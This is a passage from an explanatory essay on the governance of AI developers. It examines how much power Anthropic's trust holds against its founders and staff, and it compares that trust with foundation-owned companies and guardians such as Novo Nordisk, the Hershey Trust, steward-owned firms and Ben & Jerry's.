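Suppose, hypothetically, that the override requires the founder share and two-thirds of the Class E votes, and that 6,000 employees have one vote each. Four founders and 4,000 employees would be enough. The 97% support that OpenAI's letter received would pass almost any threshold, though people who sign a letter in a crisis may vote differently in a formal ballot.

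Employees risk much less by voting than by threatening to resign. A vote also gives the trustees a clear rule to plan around. OpenAI's directors had to guess how many people would actually leave, whereas Anthropic's trustees could estimate their support in advance and explain their reasons to the staff before acting. If the founders then called a vote and lost, the trust would be stronger than before.

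Class E shares carry no economic rights, but their holders will often own other Anthropic shares or options, so they lose money if a safety decision lowers the share price. They may still vote for the mission, and they are more likely than investors to notice if a release is reckless. The founders cannot use this override against the trust if the staff think the trust is right.

However, the trust has no control over who these voters are. Management does the hiring, so the electorate changes as the company grows. If Anthropic doubled its workforce in two years, people hired in that time under the current chief executive would hold half of the Class E votes. They could be loyal to the mission and still give him the benefit of the doubt, since they chose to work for him and may know the trustees only by name.

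Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. This stops a rival from influencing the vote by hiring thousands of Anthropic's voters. But it also takes the vote away from a safety researcher who leaves for another developer because Anthropic has become careless.

### A shield or the last word?

Supporters of the founder share can point out that it was meant to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to Weinberg and Pau's sources. The founders' stakes are small, so without the share they would have lost the general vote once the public held most of the voting stock. They have also given up some revenue for the mission. According to the filing, Anthropic has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a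 model unusually capable at cybersecurity work.

These decisions are evidence that the founders care about more than short-term profit, but they don't show that the trust can restrain the founders, because management made them itself. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, which would leave the final decision to the people the trust is supposed to check.

Each side is right about a different part of the structure. The 50.1% vote mostly protects against investors, since it took power from them and left the trust's seats alone. The override is the greater danger to the trust. Under the 2024 rule, the trust's opponents had to win over holders of 85% of the votes and most of the trust's own directors. If Mowshowitz is right, they now need a few founders who work together every day and enough of the staff those founders lead. The trust could still dismiss a chief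 executive whom investors supported, but it would struggle to do so if the founders and staff objected.

The balance will change as founders leave. Once their share expires, the executives will have fewer votes to use against the trust, but investors will control the general vote and the three seats that go with it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, so even a stronger trust might not use its power as the founders intended.

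The structure has faced only easy tests so far. The trust has elected directors, and investors have accepted its majority. The public offering alone, priced at $83 a share, raised about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November. The structure did not deter buyers, although they were also very keen to own part of a leading AI developer.

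There is no public record of the trust removing a director against the founders' wishes, of its directors outvoting the founders' directors, of founders and employees using the override, or of a court interpreting the trust agreement. A disagreement could also end privately if the trust's directors expected to lose and gave way. But the listing makes a serious disagreement harder to hide, because American securities rules now require Anthropic to report the departure of a chief executive or director within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, Anthropic must also describe the disagreement.

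## Foundation owners, trusts and veto shares: which have lasted

Anthropic's trust is three years old, but some foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for well over a century. Similar arrangements elsewhere have a more mixed record.

### How a Danish foundation keeps control

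An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a company. The founder usually creates it by giving it shares, and cannot take them back. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can sell it, and its board normally chooses its own new members. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish employment but 70% of the value of the Danish stock market.

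Many of these companies have dual-class stock, with high-vote A shares for the foundation and B shares for outside investors. The foundation's charter also usually makes preserving the company one of the foundation's purposes, and the board cannot amend the charter without approval from a government agency, the Foundation Authority. The Danish act on commercial foundations (Retsinformation, 2025) also requires the agency's consent to any extraordinary step that might endanger the charter or the foundation's survival. An investor who persuades the foundation's board therefore still needs approval from officials who gain nothing from the deal.

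The authority can demand information, call a board meeting and appoint a second auditor at the foundation's expense. It can also replace the board, though Thomsen writes that it rarely does. It checks only whether the foundation is obeying the law and its charter, so it can't overrule a business decision just because it thinks the decision is unwise.

A new Danish foundation would find this structure harder to set up. Institutional investors in Denmark have refused for decades to buy new dual-class share issues, according to Thomsen, while American investors now buy them regularly.

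### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has 77% of the votes, because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares. Novo Nordisk could issue new B shares equal to about 1.7 times all its existing shares before the foundation lost its majority of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The company's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced in October that the two had failed to agree and that the board was calling a shareholders' meeting because the foundation held a majority of the votes.

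Seven directors, including the chair, stepped down at the meeting on 14 November. Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company, was the only shareholder-elected director who stayed. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became chair of the company. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and the Californian pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors, though neither could change the result.

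Novo Nordisk's foundation had an easier task than OpenAI's nonprofit did in November 2023, because it was replacing directors rather than a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. The dispute at Novo Nordisk was also about commercial performance. It shows that the foundation can use its votes to replace directors, but not that it would use them to make the company give up profit.

Sørensen's two posts involve the same trade-off between information and independence as OpenAI's overlapping boards. He told investors he planned to stay two or three years and that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" in future, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*.

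### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40years, compared with 10% of the rest. The largest owner's stake also varied less over the period in foundation-owned companies, with a standard deviation 3.5 percentage points lower after adjustment for the size of the stake and other company characteristics. They relied less on debt, with equity equal to 52% of their assets, compared with 42% for the others.

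Family-owned companies came much closer to matching foundation-owned ones. Their largest owners' stakes varied more than foundations' stakes did, but they were not significantly more likely than foundation-owned companies to close or disappear in a merger.

The 40-year figures exaggerate the benefit of foundation ownership because of survivorship bias. A founder might typically create a foundation some 30 years after starting the company. If 80 of 100 new companies fail in their first 30 years, only the other 20 can become foundation-owned, and any that do will appear to have survived those years under foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only companies that had reached 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned ones still existed at 60, compared with 20% of the others. This comparison removes the bias from the first 30 years, but Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge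 that founders may still choose foundations for companies that were already sound.

The evidence has a bigger gap for a guardian, because the study starts with companies that foundations controlled in 2003 and so leaves out any foundation that had already sold its shares or lost its majority. A founder therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a new foundation is to keep control for 50 years.

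*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) has the same problem. It covers 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, including 97 in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. These foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than comparable companies. Schröder and Thomsen doubt that founders' choices explain this, because the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average and few founders can see that far ahead. But that average, too, includes only foundations that kept their stakes.

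Thomsen's review describes a better test, a study that compared companies switching to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't. It found no significant effect on performance. Foundation ownership probably doesn't reduce a company's profitability much, but there is no good evidence that it increases profitability. Industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for both of the larger studies. The 2018 study disclosed this only in a later correction, which added that the grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom.

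The drawback of foundation ownership is slower growth. Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, while others grew by 6.7%, which compounds to 76% and 118% over the twelve years. Thomsen attributes this to foundations avoiding share issues that would weaken their control and being reluctant to borrow for acquisitions.

### Hershey: when the guardian wanted to sell

Foundations rarely control companies in the United States. A 1969 law generally limits a private foundation and the people connected with it to 20% of a company's voting stock, and any excess they fail to sell can be taxed at 200%.

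One old exception is the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. Milton and Catherine Hershey created it in 1909 to fund a school for orphans, and in 1918 Milton gave it his controlling shares. By 2002 the trust had about a third of Hershey's equity and three-quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002). No outsider could have taken control from the trust, but that July the trustees themselves decided to explore a sale.

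The trustees had a respectable reason to consider selling Hershey. The trust existed to support a school, and more than half of its $5.9 billion was in that one company, so the children would have suffered if Hershey had failed. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for the company.

Residents of the town of Hershey and former pupils objected, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court. In September a judge temporarily blocked the sale after Fisher argued that it could irreparably harm the town. The trust's lawyer replied that Fisher was exceeding his authority, as Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods* reported. Most legal experts expected the trust to win its appeal, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*. But the appeal court only had to find that the judge had some apparently reasonable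 grounds, and it upheld the order. The trust dropped the sale that month.

Fisher preserved the trust's control, but it isn't clear that he served its purpose. His main argument concerned the town, while the trust's beneficiaries were the children. He was also running for governor, as PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* noted, and the objectors could vote. An outside enforcer can stop a guardian from giving up control, but may do so for reasons unrelated to the trust's purpose.

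The judge later ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any plan to sell, a requirement like the one OpenAI's foundation accepted in 2025. Others who care about the school have less power than the attorney general. When its alumni association sued over changes to an agreement reforming the trust, the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*.

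In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez. Fortune (2016) reported that the trust controlling Hershey held 81% of the votes, so no sale could go ahead without its approval. That same year the trust fired an executive who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a compliance chief whose letter about the trust's internal feuds had leaked. The trust had controlled Hershey for nearly a century, though this does not show that it was well run.

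### The veto share in steward-owned companies

Some smaller companies use a cheaper version of foundation control called steward-ownership. The people who run the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell them for profit, and an independent foundation holds a veto share, usually with 1% of the votes. The foundation can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that separate votes from profits. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes the American version, in which the company is a public benefit corporation, managers have all the ordinary votes and investors have all the economic rights.

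This veto would stop Fernhill's managers from selling the hearing-aid company to a rival, but not from tripling prices themselves. It protects the company's independence but leaves the mission largely to the managers.

The search engine Ecosia and the software company Sharetribe each have a veto share, according to Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership*. The Purpose Foundation in Switzerland, which has no outside owners, is one holder of such shares. A council of the companies it serves must approve elections to its board and changes to its articles. This makes the foundation hard for an outsider to take over, but it also gives the companies some influence over a foundation that may have to veto their plans. A single company that wants to sell should have little sway over the council, but the council would be a weaker safeguard if many companies needed money at once and wanted looser rules.

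A veto share normally pays no dividend, so its holder has to fund itself through gifts, grants or fees. That income is enough if nobody challenges the share, but a company that stood to gain $500 million from a sale could spend far more on lawyers than a small foundation could.

The record is also short. Ecosia and Sharetribe adopted the structure in 2018, and there is no well-known case of a foundation vetoing a sale that both managers and investors badly wanted. Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* still calls the model a niche and notes that EU countries have no legal form designed for it.

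### Ben & Jerry's: a board without shares

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger contract preserved an independent board and the company's freedom to pursue its social mission. But Unilever owned the shares, controlled the money and appointed the chief executive.

Unilever and Ben & Jerry's coexisted for two decades. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel the next year, and Ben & Jerry's board sued, then settled. In a second lawsuit, which it expanded during 2025, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and President Trump and of removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield left in September 2025, saying the company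 had lost its independence.

Unilever then spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum. In December 2025 Anuradha Mittal lost her position as chair of the independent board, after Magnum said she no longer met the criteria for serving. In July 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, warned that cuts to its funding put its operations at risk. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

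On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that, under the plain meaning of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the charity could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge new eligibility rules for the board. They could also sue on their own behalf over $4.5 million that Unilever allegedly failed to pay under the earlier settlement.

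Without deciding whether Unilever had silenced anyone, the court found that the people best placed to complain mostly had no right to sue. The agreement's drafters could have prevented this by adding a sentence that let the independent directors enforce it.

Ten days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may defend the mission well, but they know what happened to Mittal, the last chair. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they discredited her for supporting Palestinian rights. If Magnum's account is right, someone needed the power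 to remove her. Giving that power to an arbitrator would have been safer than leaving it with the owner her board was meant to check.

### Four features compared

| Guardian | Consent to changes in its rights | Own income | Outside enforcer | Company's need for new capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Needed, because of its votes | Dividends and other investments | Foundation Authority | Low |
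| Hershey Trust | Needed, because of its votes | Dividends and other investments | Attorney general and courts | Low |
| Purpose Foundation | Needed, because of its veto | None from the share | No special supervisor | Usually modest |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Protected by contract, with few rights to sue | None | No special supervisor | Met by the owner |

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as the two oldest guardians have every feature, but the details of each case help a little. Requiring the trustees' consent to a sale would not have protected Hershey's independence in 2002, because they were willing to give it. Ben & Jerry's shows the danger of a guardian depending on the owner for money.

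Income is probably the easiest feature to add. A $50 million endowment earning 4% would give Anthropic's trust $2 million a year for lawyers and technical advisers, at a tiny fraction of what the company raised in its listing. A public supervisor is harder to arrange, and Anthropic's trust has nothing comparable to the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's foundation.

AI developers can't copy the last feature, which is the ability to pay for much of their own growth. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can do this, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey have done it by selling medicines and chocolate at a profit. The Purpose Foundation's 2025 slides put the capital raised for steward-owned companies at more than €250 million and list a lack of suitable capital among the movement's problems. OpenAI raised roughly 400 times that in a single round in 2026. Special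 share classes can protect a guardian's votes through rounds of that size, but few of the guardians that have lasted faced investors whose money the company needed so badly.
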